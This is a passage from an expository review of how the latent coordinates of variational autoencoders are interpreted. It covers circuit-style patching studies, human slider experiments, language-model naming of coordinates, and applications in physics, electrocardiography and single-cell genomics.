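Scores and saliency maps treat the encoder as a single step from image to coordinate. Researchers studying language models and image classifiers have looked for circuits, which are sets of internal components that together carry out a task. Two of their methods also apply to VAEs.

Activation patching copies a neuron's activation from one run of the network into another. To test whether a neuron in the encoder carries information about size, a researcher can encode a large square and a small square and record the neuron's activation for each. The researcher then encodes the large square again with the neuron set to its activation for the small square, lets the later layers run as usual, and decodes the result. If the decoded square is smaller than before, the neuron has a causal effect on size.

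Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a component. Suppose shrinking the square moves its latent mean by a distance of 2. If we keep the original square as input and replace only one component's activations with those for the small square, and the mean moves by 0.3, that component mediates 15% of the effect.

When the encoder is a simple chain, in which each layer depends on the input only through the layer before it, both methods are informative only for parts of a layer. Patching a complete layer with activations from another image gives exactly that image's latent point, so the mediated share is 100% whichever layer is patched. Locating a factor therefore requires patching single neurons or groups of them.

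### Ninety image models

Roy and colleagues applied both methods in their 2025 study. They trained an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE with β = 4, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, DIP-VAE-II and VQ-VAE on dSprites, 3DShapes, CelebA and two sets of object images, MPI3D and SmallNORB. With three random starts for each combination, this came to 90 models. Most had about half a million parameters, and each had ten latent coordinates. The study introduced three measures:

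- Causal effect strength is the average squared change in the output when one sets a coordinate to values between −3 and 3.
- Specificity is high when that change is concentrated in a few pixels.
- Modularity is high when changes to different factors of the input affect different neurons in a layer.

The main reported finding is a trade-off between causal effect strength and disentanglement. On dSprites, moving from the ordinary VAE to the β-VAE lowered average effect strength from 8.2 to 5.0 and raised DCI disentanglement from 0.10 to 0.31. On 3DShapes, the same change lowered effect strength from 22.8 to 18.8 and raised disentanglement from 0.67 to 0.81. Across the VAE types, the correlation between the two measures was −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on 3DShapes.

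The paper concludes that the trade-off holds on all five datasets, but its own results contradict this. The correlations on CelebA and SmallNORB were positive and not significant, and the DCI calculation failed for several models on MPI3D. Each correlation also uses at most five points. Two of those points come from nearly the same model, because the study gave all three parts of β-TCVAE's KL term a weight of 1, which makes it an ordinary VAE.

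A higher β would lower the effect strength even if it did not improve disentanglement. For example, suppose the linear VAE has a noise variance of 1 and the data has a variance of 5 along some direction. Moving that direction's coordinate by 1 changes the output by a squared distance of 4 when β is 1, but only 1 when β is 4. The result is therefore better described as two effects of β than as disentanglement lowering the effect strength.

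Roy and colleagues also conclude that β = 4 leaves too few coordinates when a dataset has many factors. The β-VAE did worse than the ordinary VAE on MPI3D, which has seven factors, and its DCI score was slightly lower on CelebA. But on SmallNORB, which has five factors like dSprites, its DCI score was also lower, while its MIG was higher. According to their explanation, β switches off surplus coordinates on dSprites, but they counted all ten as active.

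Changing the random start shifted scores about as much as the differences found in these comparisons. On dSprites, the β-VAE's disentanglement ranged from 0.16 to 0.47 over three runs with otherwise identical settings. In a test of five values of β, disentanglement rose from 0.09 at β = 1 to 0.57 at β = 16, with a dip at β = 8, but this trend is only suggestive because the test used a single random start.

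The method is poorly suited to VQ-VAE, which replaces each latent vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, so most small changes to the vector have no effect. VQ-VAE's effect strength on dSprites was 0.17, although it reconstructed the images best. A proper test of such a model would have to swap list entries.

The results for the encoder's internal layers are the weakest part of the study. For the β-VAE on dSprites, the mediated share of changes in shape was 0.14 in the first convolutional layer, 0.12 in the second and 0.001 in the third. Roy and colleagues infer that the early layers encode most of the information about factors, but all that information has to pass through the third layer to reach the latent coordinates. The third layer's small value therefore does not measure how much information the layer contains.

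Modularity was almost zero in the convolutional layers and appeared mainly in the layer that computes the posterior means. On CelebA, DIP-VAE-II had the highest modularity in that layer, at 0.68, but a DCI disentanglement of only 0.07. Separate groups of neurons can each encode a mixture of correlated attributes, so distinct circuits may not have nameable meanings.

### The follow-up on tables of data

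Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, tested whether such findings apply to tabular data. They trained five types of VAE on four tables (incomes, credit defaults, bank marketing and wine) and, for comparison, on dSprites. They trained each type on each dataset from three random starts, which gave 75 models, again with ten coordinates each. All the encoders used only fully connected layers.

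The study changed several measures, so its numbers can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. It varies each coordinate over a range scaled to that coordinate's spread and averages the absolute differences in the output. It uses groups of columns, such as "education" and "employment", in place of known factors. Feature-group disentanglement applies the DCI disentanglement formula to these groups, and modularity is now an unweighted version of the same formula.

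β-VAE, the most disentangled model on dSprites in 2025, did badly on the tables:

| Dataset | Effect strength, VAE | Effect strength, β-VAE | Squared error, VAE | Squared error, β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 0.078 | 0.0003 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Credit defaults | 0.160 | 0.087 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Bank marketing | 0.130 | 0.029 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Wine | 0.173 | 0.056 | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| dSprites | 0.168 | 0.133 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

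On the income table, changing any coordinate of the β-VAE had practically no effect on the decoder's output, as expected under posterior collapse. This fits Lang and colleagues' view that heavy compression suits images better than tables. If a table's columns are scaled to a variance of 1 and are only weakly correlated, every direction has a variance near 1. By the linear cut-off, which is a rough guide here, β = 4 then removes every direction if the noise variance is above about 0.25. The result is good evidence against copying β from image studies, though Roy and colleagues tried only one value.

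Across all 75 models, effect strength had a correlation of −0.89 with reconstruction error. It distinguished the types of VAE better than any other measure, accounting for nine of the eleven significant differences, but much of what it detected could have been found from reconstruction error alone. Roy and colleagues reply that poor reconstruction is how the loss of capacity shows itself. Their reply is reasonable, but it means that effect strength adds less information beyond what reconstruction error already provides.

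Modularity averaged 0.092 on the tables, about a quarter lower than the 0.125 on dSprites, although the paper's abstract puts the difference at roughly half. The researchers attribute the difference to correlated columns. The β-VAE was the exception, with higher modularity on the tables, perhaps because only a few of its coordinates still responded. Assigning columns to groups at random gave an average modularity of 0.080 over all the models, compared with 0.099 for the meaningful groups, so most of the score does not depend on the groups being meaningful.

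The layer-by-layer mediation results did not carry over either. The mediated share was close to 1 for every layer, group and dataset, as it must be when a complete layer in a chain is frozen. This also happened on dSprites, so the method and the encoder cause it, not the tabular data. Roy and colleagues suggest that spatial structure spared the convolutional encoders of 2025 from this problem, but those encoders were also chains.

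The trade-off reported in 2025 appears on the tables but not on dSprites. Across the average results for the five VAE types, the correlation between effect strength and feature-group disentanglement is about −0.94 on the tables and −0.04 on dSprites, where the earlier study found −0.95. The β-VAE was also less disentangled than the ordinary VAE on dSprites, at 0.11 against 0.20, although its MIG was higher. These results show that the trade-off depends on how it is measured. They are not strictly a failed replication, because the new measure groups pixels by the factor that changes them most and the encoder is also different.

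Both studies are much smaller than that of Locatello and colleagues, which covered more than 12,000 models. The same four researchers ran both, so the second is not an independent check on the first. The networks in both studies are also far smaller than the ones where people most want to find circuits, and the published results mostly concern whole layers and coordinates rather than individual neurons.

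The follow-up also used logistic regression on the latent coordinates, effectively a linear probe, to predict labels such as whether a client defaulted. None of MIG, modularity and feature-group disentanglement correlated significantly with the probe's accuracy. This fits the earlier point that how the information is divided among coordinates doesn't matter to a probe that can use all of them. Specificity did better, with a correlation of 0.46 with the area under the curve, a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks cases. But that correlation pools five datasets with different labels, and the datasets that are easier to predict may simply have had more specific coordinates.

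## Whether people can understand the coordinates

A high disentanglement score shows that a coordinate follows a known factor, but it doesn't show that someone using the model would notice. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this with people in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*.

### Matching a target with sliders

Each participant saw two decoded outputs and used sliders, one per latent coordinate, to make the first output match the second. Both outputs came from the same decoder, so a match was always possible. The screen showed how closely the two agreed, and participants had to reach 90%, or 75% for MNIST. They could skip to the next target after trying for 30 seconds (45 for MNIST). Someone who knows that slider 2 changes size can set it almost at once instead of having to search.

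Ross and colleagues used dSprites, MNIST and Sinelines, a set of artificial curves that each add a straight line to a sine wave. dSprites and Sinelines each have five known factors, so for these two datasets the researchers could include a decoder whose sliders controlled those factors. They compared this decoder with a plain autoencoder and a VAE, each with five coordinates.

For MNIST, where no such decoder was possible, the models were a plain autoencoder, a VAE, a β-TCVAE, a semi-supervised β-TCVAE and InfoGAN, which learns to generate images that a second network classifies as real. The semi-supervised model had learned the digits from labels and had a separate set of buttons for them.

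The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with 15 people in each condition. On the synthetic datasets, the same 15 people tried all three models, with five targets for each. On MNIST, each person used one model, with seven targets. Ross and colleagues also watched 13 students think aloud as they worked, three on the synthetic datasets and ten on MNIST.

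| Dataset | Model | Targets matched | Rated difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 83% | 4.0 |
| MNIST | Autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 |
| MNIST | VAE | 40% | 5.9 |
| MNIST | InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 |
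| MNIST | β-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 |
| MNIST | Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 73% | 3.4 |

On both synthetic datasets, ranking the models by how well people did with them gives the same order as ranking them by DCI disentanglement score. Those scores were 0.14, 0.40 and 1 on dSprites. Even with the true factors, people missed a quarter of the dSprites targets, so 100% is not a realistic standard.

The students' comments show partial understanding. One student found that a slider of the dSprites VAE changed the shape's size and that two others moved it diagonally, which would be expected if both mixed horizontal and vertical position. Another quickly found the Sinelines VAE's sliders for slope and height but struggled with those for the wave.

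### The VAE's advantage on real images

The VAE beat the plain autoencoder by 36 percentage points on dSprites and 29 on Sinelines, but by only 2 on MNIST, where people also rated it slightly harder to use. Based on the published means and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the MNIST difference is about −19 to +23 points, so the VAE could still have a moderate advantage there, but probably not one as large as on dSprites. The smaller advantage on MNIST fits Rolínek and colleagues' finding that an ordinary VAE's axes were much less well aligned on MNIST than on dSprites.

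The β-TCVAE did better, but this may not mean that its coordinates were easier to understand. It also reconstructed the digits worst, with a squared error of 25.4 against 16.2 for the VAE, and images are easier to match when a model produces less varied ones. If the posterior collapsed completely, every latent point would decode to the same image, and everyone would succeed without moving a slider.

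Ross and colleagues reply that the semi-supervised model, with an error of 20.8, reconstructed digits better than the β-TCVAE, and people still matched more targets with it. That reply is weak because much of the model's advantage came from its digit buttons, which all ten students mentioned when they explained why it was easier. Sinelines is better evidence, because the true factors reproduce its curves exactly and people still did best with them.

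### Ten coordinates

In the online tests, Ross and colleagues tried ten coordinates only with the plain autoencoder and the semi-supervised model. The average completion rate hardly changed, falling from 38% to 35% for the autoencoder and from 73% to 71% for the semi-supervised model. But the median number of targets completed, out of seven, fell from three to one for the autoencoder and rose from five to six for the semi-supervised model.

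Doubling the coordinates from five to ten cut the autoencoder's reconstruction error from 15.5 to 7.2 but left the semi-supervised model's at 20.7, so the semi-supervised model had gained almost no information. Students who labelled its ten sliders mostly dismissed four of them, with entries such as "nothing", "ignore" and "x". The experiment therefore shows that a few idle sliders do little harm to performance, but not that people can handle ten informative coordinates if the model is good enough. Idle sliders may still hinder understanding. On a five-point scale, students' agreement that they understood many of the coordinates averaged 3.6 with five sliders and 2.4 with ten, though each figure comes from only five people.

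### Drop-out, significance and trial and error

On MNIST, Ross and colleagues kept only participants who had matched at least one target. They recruited 17 people to get 15 for the ten-coordinate semi-supervised model (88% kept), but needed 36 to get 15 for the ten-coordinate autoencoder (42% kept).

This exclusion made the worse model look better. If we count everyone excluded as having matched nothing, the completion rates become about 63% and 15%, and the gap grows from 36 to 48 percentage points. However, some failures were due to the interface rather than the latent space, because several people never realised they could click the digit buttons.

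Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they set a strict significance threshold of p = 0.00011. The difference in completion rate between the autoencoder and the true factors is significant at that threshold on both synthetic datasets. The differences between the autoencoder and the VAE on dSprites (p = 0.0009) and between the autoencoder and the five-coordinate semi-supervised model on MNIST (p = 0.0006) are not. The threshold is stricter than necessary, since many of the tests concern closely related measures. Still, the evidence is firm only for the difference between the autoencoder and the true factors, and the ranking of the models in between is tentative.

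People could also complete the task without understanding the sliders. Students who couldn't make sense of them moved one until the agreement percentage stopped rising, then went on to the next. One said this took so little thought that you could hold a conversation while doing it. None of the ten students found the MNIST autoencoder comprehensible, so its 38% completion rate online roughly indicates how often trial and error succeeds. The plain VAE's rate was about the same, at 40%.

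Understanding the sliders seemed to help with the easier models. Students who knew what the sliders did could choose the right slider and direction in advance, and online participants improved most consistently from earlier to later targets with the true factors and the semi-supervised model. The percentage was an imperfect guide, since eight of the ten students said it did not match how similar the digits looked to them.

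### Why guessing from static pictures failed

Papers usually present latent coordinates as rows of still images, so Ross and colleagues also tested whether people could learn from those. Participants saw one decoded output and had to guess whether a particular coordinate was low, medium or high. They could refer to either latent traversals or groups of examples with low, medium and high values. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

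With groups of examples, the results were:

| Dataset | Autoencoder | VAE | True factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 61% | 76% | 75% |
| Sinelines | 81% | 67% | 65% |

On the Sinelines dataset, people did best with the most entangled model, the autoencoder. Its high and low examples varied so little that participants could answer by finding the one that looked most like the output in question. One student described this as "blind trust" in visual matching, and another found hypotheses about what a coordinate meant irrelevant to the task.

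Some of the true factors were hard to judge for reasons unrelated to understanding. Rotation is circular, so shapes with values near opposite ends of the range look almost the same. In Sinelines, a wave's frequency is nearly invisible when its amplitude is small. With traversals on dSprites, people answered questions about vertical position almost perfectly but had trouble with horizontal position, which changes in the same direction as the row of images.

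With sliders, people can see all the coordinates together and get an immediate response to each change, so they can check a guess by moving another slider. Readers can't do this with a printed traversal, so a confident caption is poor evidence that they could have worked out the meaning for themselves.

### The names people gave

In the MNIST sessions, each student used the autoencoder, the β-TCVAE and the semi-supervised model, and could type a name beside each slider. Five students worked with five coordinates and five with ten. In the five-coordinate group, only 20% of the students on average named an autoencoder coordinate, while all of them named at least one coordinate in each of the other two models.

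The students agreed most about the semi-supervised model. Four of the five called its buttons "number", "digit" or "class", and all five gave one of its sliders a name related to rotation or skew. They named the β-TCVAE's coordinates less consistently, and many of the names described one digit turning into another, such as "3-5-6" or "6-7". One student called one of these coordinates "thickness", another called it "closedness" and a third called it "0-1". All three could be right, because a coordinate may have different effects on different digits.

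Ross and colleagues judged by eye which names agreed and did not calculate a measure of agreement. They also left the plain VAE out of these sessions, so the study has no names for that model's MNIST coordinates.

Face models have given similar results. For *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, the two authors, who had chosen and trained the model themselves, tried to name its 24 coordinates. They watched animations in which one coordinate at a time changed on 15 different faces. They agreed on a name for only 14 coordinates and kept one author's name for two more. The other eight received no name or no consistent one.

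A stricter procedure is to have outsiders choose a name for each coordinate from a fixed list. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, 300 participants chose among 17 options, such as age, smiling, hair length and "none of the above", for each of 11 changes to faces. They saw each change on two faces, using matching coordinates from two separately trained β-VAEs. This checks that a name applies to more than one face and still applies after retraining, which labelling a single model cannot do. But the researchers used only models they already considered well disentangled, and people agree on a name more easily when they choose from a list of sensible options than when they write their own.

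### Other user studies

No one appears to have published a replication of the slider experiment with VAEs. The closest later studies use StyleGAN2, an image generator that has a latent space but no encoder or KL term. Their sliders follow principal directions of that space.

Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022), in *GANSlider*, gave 138 people the same kind of task with between one and ten sliders for generated faces. Participants saw no agreement percentage, so they had to judge the match themselves. Each extra slider added about 19% to the number of actions and reduced accuracy. It also multiplied the odds of a better interpretability rating by 0.66, so going from five sliders to ten cuts those odds to about an eighth. *GANSlider* recommends showing at most three to five sliders at once, far fewer than the 32 coordinates of a typical CelebA model. Preview images along each slider reduced the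 number of actions, but there was no evidence that they made people faster or more accurate.

In *LatentGandr* (2026), 15 students recreated pictures of wild animals with two interfaces. The first had eight sliders for the whole latent space. In the second, students chose a neighbourhood of similar images and then explored the main directions of variation within it. Accuracy was about the same, but the second interface took more time and actions. The students found both slightly opaque, and complained that some sliders changed several features at once or overlapped with other sliders. The paper's claim that the second interface outperforms the first is therefore based on its geometric measurements, not on the students' results.

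People agreed more closely in a study of a different kind of latent space. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) applies a VQ-VAE to a language model's internal activations, so each concept is an entry in a list instead of a position on a scale. Annotators who saw visualisations of these concepts for film reviews inferred the model's prediction correctly 78% of the time, compared with 54% for concepts from a clustering method. Their agreement with one another, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.86 for the VQ-VAE concepts and 0.59 for the clustering ones. The study did not compare these concepts with continuous coordinates, so it can't show which are easier to understand.

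Tests with expert users are even rarer. In *MedVAE* (2025), three expert readers rated the quality of medical images, not the meaning of coordinates. Experts may also struggle to interpret the coordinates. According to *Multi-omic analysis of deep learning-derived phenotypes*, many traversals of an autoencoder for eye images produced only diffuse changes that were hard to interpret clinically.

In *Exploring XAI for the Arts* (2023), Bryan-Kinns, Banar and colleagues tied some coordinates of a music VAE to musical attributes and built an interface that lets people adjust them and follow the results in real time. The paper's abstract mentions no test with musicians. *Exploring Variational Auto-Encoder Architectures, Configurations, and Datasets for Generative Music Explainable AI* (2023) notes that little research exists on which models and datasets are easier to explain.

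### Names from language models

If people find naming coordinates slow and difficult, a language model might do it for them. Zhu and colleagues compared the descriptions from their automated method with those of three student annotators. One of their measures was ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many words two texts share in the same order. For a β-TCVAE, GPT-4o scored:

| Dataset | Simple question | Full method |
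|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 16 | 37 |
| 3DShapes | 30 | 49 |
| CelebA-HQ | 37 | 56 |

Most of the gain came from telling GPT-4o that both rows of images showed the same pattern. But the annotators had received the same prompts, so some of the overlap may come from shared phrasing.

Word overlap is also a poor measure of whether two descriptions agree. "The white shape gets larger from left to right" and "the white shape gets smaller from left to right" share eight of their nine words and would score 89, although they describe opposite changes. "The object grows" would score much lower against the first sentence, even though it agrees with it.

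Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o could not reliably identify positions, orientations or fine facial features. Three of the five factors in dSprites are positions or orientations. GPT-4o and the other two models they tried date from 2024, so newer models may do better.

A unit can also detect a concept reliably and still have a plausible but wrong name. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examines sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's activations into many units, few of them active at a time. One unit distinguished Italian concepts from others almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.989, but GPT-4o described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Comparing this description with a human one might not expose the error, since a person who saw the same examples might make the same mistake. A better check is to predict from the name which new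 items will give high values, and then run the encoder on them.

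## What scientists and doctors have read from latent spaces

Scientists who train a VAE on their own data can often check what a coordinate represents by comparing it with a physical measurement, a diagnosis or a gene. They need to check because, as Kalinin points out, coordinates learned from a reconstruction task are "not automatically physical variables". Some of the clearest tests come from physics, where the right answer is already known for some systems.

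### Phases of a magnet

The two-dimensional Ising model is a standard model of a magnet. It is a grid of spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1), in which neighbouring spins tend to align. The magnetisation is the average of all the spins. Below a critical temperature of 2.269, in the model's units, most spins point the same way and the magnetisation is close to 1 or −1. Above it, the up and down spins roughly cancel out, so the magnetisation is close to zero. Physicists call the magnetisation an order parameter, meaning a quantity that is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other.

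Wetzel (2017), in *Unsupervised learning of phase transitions*, trained a VAE with one latent coordinate on 50,000 simulated grids of 28 × 28 spins. The grids were simulated at temperatures from 0 to 5, and the VAE received only the spins. The latent coordinate was nearly a linear function of the magnetisation, and the encoded grids formed three clusters, with spins mostly up, mostly down or disordered. The coordinate's average absolute value also changed steeply at the critical temperature.

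In an antiferromagnet, neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions, so the ordinary magnetisation is near zero in both phases. Here the latent coordinate followed the staggered magnetisation, the average after flipping every second spin. The decoded grids showed a checkerboard, so someone who had never heard of this quantity could have worked it out from them.

Wetzel's third system was the XY model, a three-dimensional lattice of 2,744 spins that can each point in any direction in a plane. Its magnetisation has two components, and Wetzel used two latent coordinates. The ordered states spread evenly in all directions around a central cluster of disordered ones, and each state's distance from the centre corresponded to the strength of its magnetisation. This reading does not depend on how the latent axes are oriented, since rotating them leaves distances from the centre unchanged.

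These were easy cases for a VAE. When all 784 spins in each Ising grid point the same way, up in some grids and down in others, the data have a variance of 784 along the direction in which every spin rises together, compared with 1 in every direction for independent random spins. A VAE should therefore encode the magnetisation first, judging by the linear cut-off, which is only a rough guide for this decoder. Principal component analysis recovered the magnetisation slightly more accurately than the VAE.

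Wetzel also chose the number of coordinates for each physical model after some experimenting. When the VAE for the Ising model had two coordinates, one stayed very close to zero, so choosing the wrong number would have done little harm there. Wetzel hopes that VAEs will reveal unknown order parameters, but tested them only on known ones. For an unfamiliar material, the reconstruction error may be more useful than the coordinates. It also changed sharply at the critical temperature, so a physicist could use it to locate a phase transition without working out what any coordinate represents.

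### Naming the factors of an electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Each beat has a small P wave, a sharp QRS complex and a rounded T wave, and doctors routinely measure their durations and the intervals between them. Researchers therefore already have candidate names for latent coordinates.

In the largest early study, van de Leur, Bos and colleagues (2022), in *Inherently explainable deep neural network-based interpretation of electrocardiograms using variational auto-encoders*, trained a β-VAE with 32 coordinates on 1,144,331 ECGs from 251,473 patients in Utrecht. They first reduced each recording to its median beat, a single beat that represents all the beats in the recording. Judging by the latent traversals, the model used 21 coordinates. They then compared these with measurements from standard ECG software:

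| Measurement | Closest coordinate | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 10 | 0.96 | 92% |
| PR interval | 8 | 0.62 | 38% |
| QT interval | 30 | −0.52 | 27% |
| QRS duration | 25 | −0.47 | 22% |

"Heart rate" is a well-supported name for coordinate 10. In the traversal, the QT interval changes length and the T wave of the previous beat comes into view, which is how a single beat can reveal the heart rate. The other names are much less secure. Several properties are spread over more than one coordinate, such as P-wave size, which involves coordinates 6, 23 and 27. Coordinate 30 is linked both to delays in the electrical signal and to the heart's recovery after each beat.

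The researchers also used the 21 coordinates to predict diagnoses. On 965 ECGs labelled by a panel of five specialists, logistic regression reached an average area under the curve of 0.94, compared with 0.96 for a neural network given the median beats directly and 0.73 for the rule-based software. The latent space therefore contains most of the diagnostic information, but this result does not test whether the coordinates' names are accurate, because logistic regression could do equally well if the coordinates were rotated.

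The names did help expose a possible weakness in another model, which used the coordinates to detect a weakly pumping heart. One of its main predictors was a coordinate that raises the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. A raised ST segment can be a sign of an acute heart attack. Heart attacks are common among patients in a large hospital but not among people attending a screening programme, so van de Leur and colleagues warn that the model may perform worse in the general population.

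The model reconstructed rare conditions less accurately than common ones, so a doctor studying the decoded beats would see a less accurate picture of them. Reconstructions had an average correlation of 0.91–0.92 with the originals for common patterns such as a normal rhythm, but only 0.62–0.70 for suspected heart attacks with a raised ST segment and for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm.

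### The same factors in another hospital

A later study tested whether the factors were useful on another continent. Van de Leur, Bivona and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of an explainable electrocardiogram-only deep learning algorithm*, examined 161 patients in Virginia who had received a pacemaker that coordinates the two sides of the heart. After six months, the heart had not shrunk as hoped in 71 of them. A model fitted to 1,306 Dutch patients predicted who these would be with a C-statistic of 0.67, close to its 0.69 in the Netherlands. (For yes-or-no outcomes, the C-statistic is the same as the area under the curve.)

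The usual ECG criterion, a pattern called left bundle branch block, scored 0.51. But 87% of the Virginia patients had this pattern, so the criterion would have scored only about 0.65 even if the other 21 or so had all been non-responders. *Quest for the ideal assessment of electrical ventricular dyssynchrony* reports that the factors also did better than European guideline criteria among the Dutch patients, scoring 0.69 against 0.57 at predicting death, a heart transplant or the need for a mechanical heart pump.

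The prediction relied most on coordinate 9. Varying it turned left bundle branch block into right bundle branch block, which fits the established view that the treatment works by correcting a delay on the left side. This supports the interpretation, although the researchers knew what they expected to find.

The 2026 study also shows that a coordinate's name can stop applying when a model is retrained. The team had retrained the VAE because the first version accepted beats from only one manufacturer's system. In the 2022 model, coordinate 9 was among those linked to the heart's recovery after a beat, while coordinates 25, 26 and 30 represented bundle branch block. Anyone using the 2022 names with the new model would have misread its most important coordinate.

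### Coordinates that resist naming

In *Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants*, Sieliwonczyk, Sau and colleagues (2025) trained a VAE on 1,048,778 median ECG beats from a hospital in Boston, then applied it to the UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on about half a million people. The model used 20 of its 30 coordinates, and its reconstructions had an average correlation of 0.95 with the Biobank ECGs.

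Coordinate 9 of this model had a correlation of 0.78 with the QT interval, and coordinate 1 had a correlation of 0.77 with the PQ interval (also called the PR interval). However, 13 of the 20 coordinates had no correlation above 0.3 with any of 11 standard measurements. Sieliwonczyk and colleagues make the plausible but untested suggestion that such coordinates may represent features with no agreed definition, such as notches or slurred edges in the waveform.

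The list of measurements was also narrow. Three of the 11 are different ways of measuring heart rate, and none covers wave height or ST segment level. A cardiologist might recognise some of the 13 coordinates from their traversals. The low correlations show only that these coordinates are not simple copies of the usual measurements.

Researchers can use genetics to test whether a coordinate reflects something real, even if it has no name. Sieliwonczyk and colleagues looked for common genetic variants associated with each coordinate in 31,118 people. They found 65 associated regions of the genome, compared with 51 for the standard measurements. They found 27 regions only with the coordinates and 13 only with the standard measurements.

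Coordinate 10, for example, is one of the 13 without a counterpart among the standard measurements, yet people with rare damaging variants of *MYBPC3*, a gene with an established role in heart muscle disease, tended to have different values of it. The VAE was not trained on genetic data, so this association is independent evidence that coordinate 10 captures something about the heart, but it does not identify what that is.

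The researchers also tested 46 regions that nobody had previously linked to the ECG, using 18,987 additional participants. Six again had an effect in the same direction, with p < 0.05. Chance alone would produce about one such result, so most of the six are probably genuine.

The genetic results complicate the claim that the coordinates are independent. No two coordinates had a correlation above 0.31 across people, but genetic correlations between pairs were as high as 0.79, which means that many of the same genetic variants influence both coordinates in such a pair.

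### What a readable model loses

Van de Leur and colleagues concluded in 2022 that ECG models could be made interpretable "without performance reduction". A larger comparison disagrees. Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, trained a VAE on more than three million ECGs from Boston and Brazil and predicted each patient's age, sex and risk of death within five years. The age column gives the average error in years, and the other two give the area under the curve:

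| Model and input | Age | Sex | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, ten-second recording | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Large network, median beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Large network, VAE reconstruction of the beat | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Small network, latent coordinates | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear model, latent coordinates | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

In the table, replacing the median beat with its reconstruction makes all three predictions worse, so the VAE discards useful detail even though its reconstructions look almost perfect. Replacing the small network with a linear model makes the predictions of age and sex even worse, but only the linear model lets a doctor see directly how much each coordinate contributes to a prediction.

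The difference from the 2022 result is smaller than it seems. For two of their three tasks, van de Leur and colleagues fed the coordinates into decision trees, which can combine them in ways a linear model cannot, so the small network is a closer comparison than the linear model. Their neural network also received median beats, so the comparison left out any information in the rhythm between beats.

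Patlatzoglou and colleagues interpret the gap between the small network and the linear model as a sign that the coordinates are entangled. But a linear model can also fail when each coordinate has one clear meaning. For example, if both very fast and very slow heart rates were associated with a higher risk of death, predicting that risk would require a nonlinear model even from a coordinate that measured heart rate perfectly.

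The number of ECG factors depends on the model's information limit and training data, so it is not a fixed property of the heart. Raising the limit from 25 to 200 nats increased the number of informative coordinates from 18 to 51. Adding the Brazilian data and raising the limit to 250 nats increased it to 80. Models with about 20 coordinates are easier to survey partly because they omit finer details, such as the exact height of some QRS peaks.

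### A decoder that lists its genes

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active thousands of genes are in each cell. Decoding such data gives a long row of numbers instead of a picture, so traversals are hard to read. Svensson, Gayoso and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable factor models of single-cell RNA-seq via variational autoencoders*, avoided this problem by making the decoder linear. The encoder remained a neural network, but the predicted activity of gene g now depends on a weighted sum of the d coordinates:

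w_g1 z₁ + w_g2 z₂ + … + w_gd z_d

Each coordinate therefore has one weight for every gene. Sorting these weights gives a list of the genes that rise or fall together along that coordinate. The list is the same for every cell because a coordinate's weights do not depend on the values of the other coordinates. The decoder therefore cannot compute products such as the earlier example, z₁ × z₂.

Svensson and colleagues fitted 20 coordinates to 125,775 cells from 411 mouse embryos. Along coordinate 2, the genes *Pou5f1* and *Tdgf1* varied together. Earlier research had shown that both are important in the epiblast, the tissue that develops into the body of the embryo. Coordinate 17 was associated with beta-globin genes, which red blood cells use to make haemoglobin. On a plot of these two coordinates, epiblast cells, developing red blood cells and extraembryonic endoderm cells formed separate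 groups.

Earlier research on the genes provides an independent check. The cell types are a weaker check because biologists usually assign them from the same gene measurements that the VAE receives. The paper is also somewhat inconsistent about coordinate 17. It links the coordinate to red blood cells, but uses it to distinguish epiblast from endoderm and uses coordinate 2 to distinguish epiblast from red blood cells. The cell types are clearly separated when plotted on these two coordinates, but the meaning of each axis is less certain.

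A linear decoder lets biologists read each latent coordinate as a list of genes, but different sets of coordinates can give the same predictions. For example, rotating a coordinate for epiblast genes and one for globin genes together by 45° could leave every prediction unchanged, but each new list would mix genes from both tissues. Biologists should therefore check that a list reappears after retraining before they treat its genes as working together.

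The linear decoder also reconstructed the data less accurately than an ordinary one. One variant forces the coordinates to be positive and add up to 1, so that each cell is a mixture of typical cells. This made it easier to group cells that use the same set of genes under one coordinate, but the error was even higher. A version with ten coordinates processed nearly two million cells in under an hour on a consumer graphics card.

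Later methods are designed to reduce this loss or to name the coordinates in advance. *siVAE* keeps a nonlinear decoder for cells and adds a second decoder for genes and a term in the training objective that encourages interpretability. In the paper's tests, it performed better than the linear decoder. *Towards the Next Generation of Data‐Driven Therapeutics Using Spatially Resolved Single‐Cell Technologies* describes VEGA, which uses groups of genes that the user supplies. Because biologists have already defined these groups, VEGA's coordinates are easier to name, but it is less suited to finding an unexpected group.

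### Neurons as an outside measurement

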